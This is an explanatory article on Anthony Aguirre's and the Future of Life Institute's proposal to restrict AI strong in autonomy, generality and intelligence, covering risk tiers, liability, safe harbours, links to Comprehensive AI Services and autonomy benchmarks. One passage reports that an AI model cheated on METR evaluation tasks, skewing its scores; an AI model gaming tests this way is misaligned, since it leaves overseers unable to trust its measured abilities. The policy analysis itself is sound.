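# Restricting AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence: the at-most-two rule and its relation to Comprehensive AI Services

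## The proposal and the background it assumes

In early 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit he heads, proposed regulating artificial intelligence according to three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or consequential actions without significant human oversight. Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't specifically trained for, and to learn new ones. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A system strong in all three would face the heaviest restrictions, while a system that lacks at least one would count as a tool that people can govern.

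The scheme appears in two documents. The Future of Life Institute published *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) on 6 February as a short briefing for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. A month later, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) developed the same idea over some sixty pages and added an argument that the world should want it.

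Many useful AI systems would face lighter rules. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might run many kinds of errands on its own but be too weak to do much damage. A system with broad, expert knowledge might only answer questions. Aguirre would leave the makers of such systems under ordinary liability law, where a victim usually has to show that somebody was at fault. The strictest liability would apply to systems in the "triple intersection", Aguirre's term for the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

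The at-most-two rule is the idea that AI should be strong in no more than two of the three properties. The name makes the proposal sound slightly stricter than it is. The only outright ban applies above certain limits on computing power, and it could later be revised internationally. Otherwise, a developer could win approval for a system strong in all three by guaranteeing that it stays under control. Few developers could give that guarantee today, though, and Aguirre hopes the burden of giving it will lead companies not to build such systems.

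### Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute

Aguirre came to AI from theoretical physics, having worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics, and is still a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In a 2025 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Aguirre said the change of direction began about ten years earlier, when a small group including the physicist Max Tegmark started thinking about the long-term future and the technologies that might transform it. Aguirre also helped create Metaculus, the forecasting platform whose forecasts the essay relies on for its claim that human-level AI may be only a few years away.

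According to its *Our history*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. It became known for bringing researchers together, first in Puerto Rico in 2015 and then at a 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for the field. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that asked for a pause on training any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

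The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an advocate, and readers should treat its briefing as advocacy. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, supports a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, and favours AI that solves particular human problems. Aguirre presents the essay as a personal statement that is compatible with FLI's official position but does not replace it. In practice, the two differ little. FLI had published a closely similar table of risk tiers a month earlier, and the people Aguirre thanks for comments on the manuscript include Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, both members of FLI's board. The briefing and the essay do, however, differ on some of the proof they would require from developers.

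### Trained models, narrow and general

Programmers write the instructions for an ordinary computer program, but a modern AI system learns its task from data. This training produces a model, usually a neural network, which is a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Suppose a network is being trained to label photographs. Given a picture of a cat, it produces a probability for each possible label, perhaps 40 per cent for "cat" and 35 per cent for "dog". Its score depends on how much probability it gave the right label. The training procedure calculates which small changes to the weights would raise that score, makes them, and moves on to the next picture. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network labels cats reliably, though its engineers still cannot tell from the weights how it does so.

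Aguirre distinguishes narrow from general AI by what it is trained to do and how broad its resulting abilities are. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining for anything else. A chess program, for example, can find moves that no grandmaster foresaw, but it can only play chess. General-purpose AI handles a wide range of tasks, including many it wasn't trained for. Aguirre puts large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in this second group, although some people call them narrow because they are trained to predict the next word. Aguirre argues that human text contains arithmetic, computer code, legal argument and much else, so a model can predict it well only by learning to do some of those things. Further training on human feedback then rewards the model for doing many different tasks well.

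That breadth makes a general system harder to anticipate. An inspector can list in advance what a chess program will be able to do, but may not be able to predict a general system's range of tasks, kinds of behaviour or particular outputs. GPT-4, for example, turned out to have abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen.

### Passive systems and agents

An AI system that gives a traveller a list of flights to Lisbon is working as a passive system, because it supplies information and leaves the traveller to choose and buy. If the system chooses the flight, fills in the passport number and buys the ticket itself, it is working as an agent. There is a continuous range between the two, and an agent becomes more autonomous as it needs less human input.

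Acting is harder than answering because errors compound. If a task takes 20 steps and every step must go right, a system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete the task only about 54 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Aguirre uses this arithmetic to explain why the general systems of early 2025 still worked mainly as assistants, although companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". The leading systems now routinely work as agents.

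Much of what turns an assistant into an agent is added outside the trained model. Engineers give the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and write "scaffolding", ordinary software that passes outputs between components. For example, one copy of a model might propose several solutions to a mathematics problem, a second copy check them and a third write up the result. Aguirre calls such assemblies composite systems. Because modest additions like these can turn a system that answers questions into one that acts, the proposal counts a system as passive only if it can do little without direct human involvement even after modest modification.

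Autonomy is distinct from whose wishes a system serves. An agent may obey its user, or it may act mainly on its own goals and limits, which Aguirre calls being "sovereign". Alignment is the question of whether AI systems do what people want. Autonomy and sovereignty are still linked in Aguirre's view, because highly autonomous systems tend towards sovereignty and both traits make behaviour harder to predict.

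### What the essay means by AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as "human-level AI". Aguirre objects that people differ too much in any given kind of mental work for there to be a single human level. He adds that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine could be far ahead of people in one and well behind in another. Companies have not agreed on a definition either. Leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

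Aguirre therefore sets out a ladder of terms for general-purpose AI, with comparisons to make each rung easier to picture.

| Term | What the system can do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | A broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional | A smart but limited temporary worker |
| Expert-competitive | Most tasks at human expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | An expert who does independent work and only occasionally makes a silly mistake |
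| Full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, on its own, with the ability to learn new skills | The ten most capable people one knows of, rolled into one |
| Superintelligence | Feats beyond any human or group of humans | A different and more advanced civilisation |

Full AGI is a very high standard that no person meets. Aguirre gives the example of a research hospital, where one such system could read all the incoming patient data, follow every new medical paper, design treatments, manage clinical trials and draw up the staff rota. It could do this for several hospitals at once. An organised crime syndicate could use the same abilities.

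Aguirre also reads AGI as Autonomous General Intelligence, with one letter for each property, and the briefing does the same. This sense does not quite match the one on the ladder, where full AGI means top expert performance at essentially everything. The triple intersection has a lower threshold, since a general system needs only ordinary expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks to count as strong in intelligence. A system could therefore fall under the heaviest restrictions well before it became full AGI.

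Aguirre calls the limits that AI development should not cross "Gates", and proposes closing them before full AGI and superintelligence. Tool AI stays within these limits and under human control, either because it does not combine all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence or because it comes with guarantees. Aguirre does not claim that tools are inherently safe, and compares the difference between Tool AI and AI beyond the Gates to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

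### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation an AI system uses, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total used to make a model. Aguirre gives a range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the leading models of early 2025. If every person on Earth did one operation every five seconds without stopping, that much calculation would take them around a billion years.

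The proposal also limits the speed of inference, which means running the finished model, and measures it in FLOP per second. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model running at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second can handle text about as fast as a person does. Some newer systems use far more because they work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test of abstract reasoning that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match their speed, it would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP per second, which is also the legal cap Aguirre proposes.

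Compute matters to the scheme because a regulator can measure it. Chips and data centres can count operations, but no instrument measures generality or autonomy. Aguirre uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and accepts that both proxies are crude. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, but its training took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, so a cap on compute would not restrict it. The scheme therefore uses the caps as a backstop and the three properties to distinguish between systems more finely.

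### Comprehensive AI Services and the two questions

Six years before the proposal, K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. In CAIS, general ability comes from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and one of those services develops new services. A translation service, a leading example, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but only turn one text into another. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) briefly summarizes CAIS and describes how one service might model the world, another plan and a third make decisions. Together they can be very competent, although each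 has limited resources and only a short-term goal.

The 2025 proposal resembles that work, since both prefer tools to a single general agent. Drexler presented CAIS at FLI's workshop on beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico in January 2019. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), compare the agent view, on which autonomous AGI is "uniquely valuable", with the services view, on which it is "needlessly risky". Aguirre is on the list of attendees, *Beneficial AGI Participants* (Future of Life Institute, 2019). He had therefore probably met the idea, but his attendance is only weak evidence that it was the source of a regulatory scheme six years later.

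The suspicion that the three-property scheme descends from CAIS combines two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether Aguirre and FLI drew the scheme from CAIS, which citations, dates and their stated reasons can help answer. The second is whether the scheme logically depends on CAIS being true. Either answer could be yes while the other is no, since people can borrow an idea and defend it on new grounds, or arrive independently at a rule that works only if someone else's theory is right.

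The second question needs some care over what "true" means, because Drexler described CAIS as mostly descriptive and only partly prescriptive. The descriptive part is an account of how AI development is going and where it leads. The claim most relevant to the at-most-two rule is narrower. It says that a collection of bounded services could deliver what people want from general AI, so a general autonomous agent would add little value. If that claim is false, the rule might lose its justification, or keeping it might only mean giving up more of AI's benefits.

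## How the three properties are defined, and which systems have them

Aguirre gives working definitions of the three properties in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, below the table of risk tiers. Each definition describes what makes a system "strong" in one property and lists a few systems that qualify and a few that don't. The number of properties in which a system is strong would determine its tier, and therefore its developer's duties.

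A system is strong in autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world "without significant human oversight or intervention". Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots have strong autonomy. GPT-4 and image classifiers lack it.

Strong generality requires a wide scope of use, success at tasks the developers didn't specifically train the system to do, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. The examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, go, shogi and dozens of Atari video games. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators don't meet this definition.

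Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. To count as strongly intelligent, a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 have strong intelligence, while GPT-4 and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, do not. Scores that Aguirre cites elsewhere in the essay give a rough idea of the threshold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, human experts average 70 per cent. GPT-4o, a later variant of GPT-4, scored 56 per cent and o3 scored 88.

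These definitions are unfinished as legal terms. Aguirre wants groups of companies to write the detailed standards with government agencies and non-profit organisations, so some of the gaps exist only because the details have not been written yet.

### The eight combinations

Rating a system as strong or not strong in each property gives eight possible combinations. The appendix names ten kinds of system, but Aguirre rates only GPT-4 there on all three properties. Examples from the main text fill in most of the rest.

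| Strong in | Systems that fit | What the essay leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| None | Siri | Siri's autonomy |
| Autonomy only | An auction-bidding bot | Whether trading bots belong here, since Aguirre rates only their autonomy |
| Generality only | GPT-4; a small language model | Nothing |
| Intelligence only | AlphaFold; AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program | AlphaFold's autonomy, though it only makes predictions |
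| Autonomy and generality | A capable but limited personal assistant | Which real product would qualify |
| Autonomy and intelligence | Perhaps a self-driving car | The car's intelligence |
| Generality and intelligence | A passive "oracle" that only answers questions; perhaps o3 and MuZero | The autonomy of o3 and MuZero |
| All three | No AI system as of March 2025, only humans | Whether o3 with added tools came close |

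The self-driving car is hard to classify because the definition doesn't specify which drivers it has to match. A car might drive as well as a careful commuter but worse than a professional driver. It would then be strong in two properties when compared with the commuter, but perhaps in only one when compared with the professional.

o3's classification depends on the tools and scaffolding attached to it. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre suggests that o3 with these additions was "possibly" expert-competitive, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. Expert-competitive systems have significant but limited autonomy, so this version of o3 was already near the triple intersection. Its intelligence rating is also uncertain, since a few technical subjects may not amount to a broad range of tasks.

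MuZero is the strangest entry, because most people would call a game-playing program narrow. Aguirre describes narrow AI as AI that needs retraining for new tasks, and DeepMind trained a separate copy of MuZero for each game, so the copy that plays chess can't play go. The training method is general, since it worked on many games without being given their rules, but a single trained copy isn't general in the sense the appendix requires.

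MuZero might also count as highly autonomous, since it can play a whole game of go, well over a hundred moves, without help. The definition of autonomy covers "many-step tasks and/or" complex actions that are "real-world relevant", and the last phrase may apply only to the actions. If so, MuZero would be strong in all three properties, and a program for playing board games would belong in the same class as AGI. Aguirre surely doesn't intend this. A drafter could prevent it by requiring real-world effects for both tasks and actions, and by rating trained systems instead of training methods.

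### Expert level or superhuman

The appendix sets the bar for intelligence at human-expert level, but the main text often sets it higher. Aguirre's summary describes Tool AI as avoiding the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and "superhuman intelligence". A later passage lists general systems "at human but not superhuman level" among the useful tools that people could still build.

Suppose an agent can do the work of a competent accountant, programmer or solicitor without supervision, but no better than a good human professional. It might be a tool under the main text's wording, but it is strong in all three properties according to the appendix.

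Aguirre wants to prohibit full AGI and superintelligence, and also to manage expert-competitive systems that come near them. The expert threshold could therefore mark where the heaviest duties begin, and the superhuman threshold the limit that developers should not pass. This is probably the best reading, but Aguirre never states it explicitly. Of the two, the expert threshold would bind developers, because the tier table and the liability rules both use it. The liability rules define a "weak" system as one roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.

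Even that threshold is imprecise, since Aguirre doesn't say which experts count or how often a system must match them. The choice of experts would matter a great deal for a general model, which may outdo specialists in chemistry but make beginners' mistakes in planning a project.

### Autonomy that other people can add

The phrase "can easily be made to" closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could sell a very capable model with no tools, call it passive, and leave customers to connect it to a web browser and a bank account. The drawback is that a model's classification then depends on software its developer may not have written.

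GPT-4 is awkward to classify. Aguirre lists it as lacking strong autonomy, but engineers had already built software wrappers that turned it into an agent. One of them, AutoGPT, released in 2023, let the model work in a loop towards a goal the user set.

GPT-4 probably wasn't good enough to make much use of the wrapper, since its errors compounded over long tasks. A better model inside the same wrapper might qualify.

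A model could therefore change class without any change to its weights. For example, a passive system could become autonomous if an outside programmer released a better wrapper. The essay doesn't specify how much work still counts as "easily". An afternoon of programming presumably counts, but a month of further training might not.

### Levels of AGI

An earlier framework, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023), treated autonomy quite differently. It graded AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality is either narrow or general,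 and a general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks.

In September 2023 a team at Google DeepMind put ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI, "Emerging", which is about equal to an unskilled person. They classed AlphaFold and AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, also plays chess, shogi and go, so under their scheme a system that masters several board games is still narrow. Aguirre's treatment of MuZero therefore looks like the outlier.

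The percentiles also show how easily a narrow system could qualify as intelligent. Morris and colleagues rated grammar checkers such as Grammarly as "Expert" narrow AI. If Aguirre's expert level means something similar, a grammar checker is strong in intelligence and is in the same class as AlphaFold. This may not matter much, because the lower tiers allow for differences in risk, but it means the number of strong properties is a crude guide to how dangerous a system is.

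Autonomy has a separate scale in this framework, with six levels that describe how people and AI work together. At level 1 a person controls the task and uses AI as a tool, at level 2 the AI is a consultant that acts only when asked, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't require their use, so a designer could still deploy a very capable model as a consultant.

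A regulator who defines autonomy by deployment has to inspect each product. Aguirre instead defines it by the system's potential, so a regulator can classify a model once, by the most autonomous use that is easy to reach. The product-based approach describes present risk more accurately, but a customer can change the product after the inspection. Aguirre's approach suits a rule that takes effect before training, when nobody knows all the products that will use the model, but it treats a chat service as if it were already an agent.

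### Measuring generality and intelligence

Since the essay appeared, researchers have tried to grade these properties more finely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity covers the planning and balancing of subgoals, and generality is the range of tasks and domains. They then rated four systems:

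| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude with tools have the same autonomy, since each can take a long series of steps without help. They differ in efficacy, because AlphaGo's moves affect only a game while Claude can operate a computer. Aguirre's definition of autonomy combines the freedom to act, the effect of the actions and the length of the task into one property. Treating these three separately would also solve the problem with MuZero.

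Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't include intelligence as a dimension, so their ratings don't convert directly into Aguirre's classes. They assigned the ratings by judgement, and they note that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. They agree with Aguirre that adding tools can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, so they recommend reassessing agents regularly, for each deployment.

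*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a leading psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and long-term memory, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

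Tegmark and Tallinn, the FLI board members who commented on Aguirre's manuscript, are among the definition's authors, but it differs from Aguirre's. Its standard is one educated person, whereas Aguirre's full AGI has to equal top experts at nearly everything, and it leaves out autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out this omission and adds that the score doesn't require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Aguirre's definition of generality does require something close to that, because a general system must succeed at tasks outside its specific training.

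Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. They could learn a new task from examples in a conversation but not remember it in the next conversation. Aguirre still rates GPT-4 as strong in generality, which requires a significant ability to learn new tasks, so learning within a conversation must be enough to meet that requirement.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. A system can score nine points for processing speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system that scores 90 per cent but has no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. A regulator using Aguirre's scheme would still have to turn that profile into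 a yes-or-no judgement.

### Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

The best-known measure related to autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then let an AI agent attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time *t*:

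p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *a* reflects the agent's overall ability, and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which p(*t*) equals one half. An agent with a horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time.

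The time horizon of o3, meaning the length of task it could complete, was nearly two hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's work. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

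The figures for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR's January 2026 revision of its test suite had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Cheating can also distort the results. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimates as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success.

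The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for this. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of human time don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

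Time horizons only partly fit Aguirre's definition of autonomy. They measure whether an agent can complete many-step tasks without help, but finishing those tasks takes skill, so the measure mixes autonomy with intelligence. The main figure is also based on a 50 per cent success rate. A manager whose agent fails half its week-long assignments would still have to check the work, and that checking might count as significant oversight. METR's method can give the horizon at 80 per cent success, which is shorter and perhaps fits the definition better.

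Most of these results come from software tasks, so they provide little evidence about generality. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

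### A definition in a Senate bill

A bill in the US Congress joins similar properties in statutory language. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate that September. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics together, or that someone can easily modify to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
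- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The bill's first characteristic is close to Aguirre's autonomy, but its requirements for time and setting are stricter. The second combines generality and intelligence. Self-modification doesn't correspond to any of Aguirre's three properties. The bill treats added software in nearly the same way as Aguirre's appendix, by counting what a system could easily become with it.

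The word "superintelligence" is misleading here because the bill's definition requires only human-level performance. A system could meet that part of the definition and still fall well short of what Aguirre means by full AGI or superintelligence.

The definition would also have little direct legal force. The duties in the bill apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it is superintelligent. These developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would, among other things, help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence and suggest what to do about it. The bill therefore shows that legislators can describe such a combination of properties, but it gives courts no test to apply. Legisletter's page on the bill lists its referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

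### One model in two uses

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of these definitions. Suppose OpenAI offers two versions with the same weights. The first is a chat assistant that can only reply in text. The second has a browser, a computer to run programs on, and permission to work on a task for days.

GPT-6 Astra is strong in generality because it can converse on most subjects, which was enough for GPT-4 to qualify. It is very likely strong in intelligence too. Aguirre gave o3 that rating, and GPT-6 Astra completes far longer technical tasks than o3. Its weakness on work that needs judgement leaves some doubt, but the appendix requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks, not all of them.

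The agent version is also strong in autonomy. Even if its true horizon were less than half the reported working week, it could still finish multi-step tasks that take a person a couple of days. The chat version is strong in autonomy too by Aguirre's wording, because OpenAI could turn it into the agent version by connecting the tools. Without them, it takes no actions, and a person reads every answer before anything happens.

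| Framework | GPT-6 Astra as a chat assistant | GPT-6 Astra as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's appendix | Strong in all three properties | Strong in all three properties |
| Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale | Level 2, consultant | Level 4 or 5, expert or agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions | Autonomy and efficacy around 2 | Autonomy and efficacy 3 or higher |

OpenAI might reply that its customers can't easily convert the chat version, particularly if it blocks automated access and keeps the weights secret. The appendix doesn't specify whose ability to modify the system counts. If only customers' ability counts, a well-guarded chat service could be passive and so have just two strong properties. If the ability of the developer's engineers counts too, almost no leading language model could be passive, because the company that trained it can nearly always add the tools.

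## What the rules would do to systems with one, two or three properties

If a regulator counted a chat service as strong in two of the three properties, the company behind it could start training once it had registered with a national authority. If the regulator counted the service as strong in all three, the company would need the authority's approval before training and, before release, would have to guarantee that it could control the system.

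### The five risk tiers

Aguirre sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. RT-0 to RT-3 depend on how many of the three properties are strong, and RT-4 depends on compute.

| Tier | Systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
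| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus a list of required safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in running | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

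A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the average time between failures, and Aguirre wants the same from AI developers. A guarantee should state the probability of some event and give a reason to believe that number. For example, the developer of a system that manages a hospital's drug supply might have to show that the system's yearly chance of causing a major accident is below one in a million.

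Auditors would also "red-team" any system strong in two properties, which means trying to make it misbehave. They would test it both from the outside, as a user could, and with access to its internal workings. Developers who publish their models' weights would not be exempt. Regulators should assume that somebody will remove any safeguard that users can remove from a widely available model.

"Any two are allowed" is therefore a rough summary of the rules. An authority could refuse a system strong in two properties if its safety case failed. The developer would also need approval wherever people could use the system, so a worldwide service might have to satisfy dozens of authorities. Even a system strong in one property could face stricter requirements. For example, Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

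The table would also allow systems strong in all three properties if their developers could show that the systems are secure against cyberattacks, controllable, aligned with human values and robust to malicious use, and that they have a kill switch nobody can remove. Some of these requirements are ordinary engineering, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a general system is aligned with human values, so a strict regulator could reject every application on that ground alone.

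### Liability and safe harbours

Regulation on this scale takes years; the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half to go from proposal to law. Aguirre would therefore start with liability, which legislators can tighten before detailed technical standards exist.

Companies would face strict liability, and joint and several liability, for systems with all three properties. Strict liability makes a company responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies it to activities such as transporting explosives and keeping wild animals. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves.

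Suppose an AI agent empties a customer's bank account. One company trained the model, another adapted it for banking and a third runs it on its servers. Under ordinary fault-based law, the customer would have to prove which company's carelessness caused the loss, which may be impossible when nobody can explain the model's behaviour. Under Aguirre's scheme, the customer could claim compensation from any of the three companies without proving fault.

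Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. Aguirre argues that a fine imposed after years of litigation would mean little to companies of this size. Judges could also issue injunctions ordering companies to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

A safe harbour is a condition which, if met, spares a developer the stricter form of liability. Any one of these five would be enough:

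- **Small:** the system's training compute and running speed are at least ten times below the caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second.
- **Weak:** it performs below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- **Passive:** it can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
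- **Controllable:** its developer can prove that it is safe, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

A developer claiming that a system is small would only need to supply credible estimates of its compute. The other claims would require a safety case approved by a government agency or an auditor the agency has accredited.

The safe harbours don't quite match the tiers. For example, an expert-level agent that handles only travel, expenses and diaries may not be strong in generality, but its tasks may be too varied to count as "fixed and quite limited". It could then belong in RT-2 and still face strict liability.

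The safe harbour for small systems creates a more serious mismatch between the tiers and the liability rules. A system strong in all three properties but trained with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP would belong in RT-3, so its developer would need approval and a guarantee, yet would face only ordinary liability because the system is small. This hardly mattered in March 2025, when no system of any size was strong in all three, but it becomes more important as developers learn to get more ability from less compute, especially if the liability law takes effect years before the tiers.

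Liability is also limited, however the rules are written, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. Once regulation is in place, companies would qualify for the safe harbour by following it.

### An assistant that gains properties

Suppose a company sells an assistant to dental practices and keeps improving it.

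| Version | What it does | Strong in | Tier | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers questions about opening hours from a fixed list | Nothing | RT-0 | Ordinary |
| 2 | Uses a small language model to discuss almost any subject, with an amateur's accuracy | Generality | RT-1 | Ordinary |
| 3 | Orders supplies, chases insurers and pays bills for days without supervision | Generality, autonomy | RT-2 | Ordinary, because it is weak |
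| 4 | Does all this and also works at the level of expert dentists, accountants and lawyers | All three | RT-3 | Strict, unless it is small or provably controllable |
| 5 | Does the same work with a model trained on 2 × 10^27 FLOP | All three | RT-4 | Does not arise, because nobody may build it |

The second version might face no new requirements, though an authority could ask for a safety case if patients used it for medical advice. The third would have to be registered and audited.

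The move to the fourth version is difficult because the company needs approval before training, when it may not know how good the new model will be. It might register the training run as RT-2 and then discover that the finished model performs at expert level. The table doesn't specify what should happen in that case. A regulator would have to rely on forecasts of ability, or require approval for any training run that might plausibly reach expert level.

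The company could also avoid RT-3 by selling the expert model as an adviser that only answers questions and keeping the weaker model for errands. Each product would then be strong in two properties, if the regulator accepted that the adviser was passive. Aguirre hopes that strict liability will push companies towards choices like this.

### How a ban becomes a licence

Aguirre writes that the Gate "must remain closed" to full AGI and superintelligence, and presents the proposed measures as a way to prohibit them. But no row of the table bans full AGI. A system that matched the best human experts at nearly everything but took only 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train would fall into RT-3, and its developer could apply for a licence.

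The gap follows from Aguirre's view that a workable ban needs as crisp a definition as possible and that inspectors must be able to check whether a developer has broken it. People will probably never agree on exactly when a system becomes AGI, but they can agree on whether a training run used more than 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre therefore bases the ban on compute and leaves the harder judgements to a licensing authority.

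The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, gives a version that is easier to reconcile with the table: systems that combine all three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". The force of this conditional ban depends on what the regulator accepts as a guarantee. If the regulator demands mathematical proof, nobody will get a licence for a long time, but a government that feared losing an AI race might accept much weaker evidence.

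Aguirre is also inconsistent about when the guarantee is due. The main text would require guarantees of safety, security and controllability before the most capable systems are developed. The table would require only an approved plan before training, and the guarantee would not be due until deployment. Under the table's version, a company could spend billions training a system strong in all three properties and then fail to show that it was safe.

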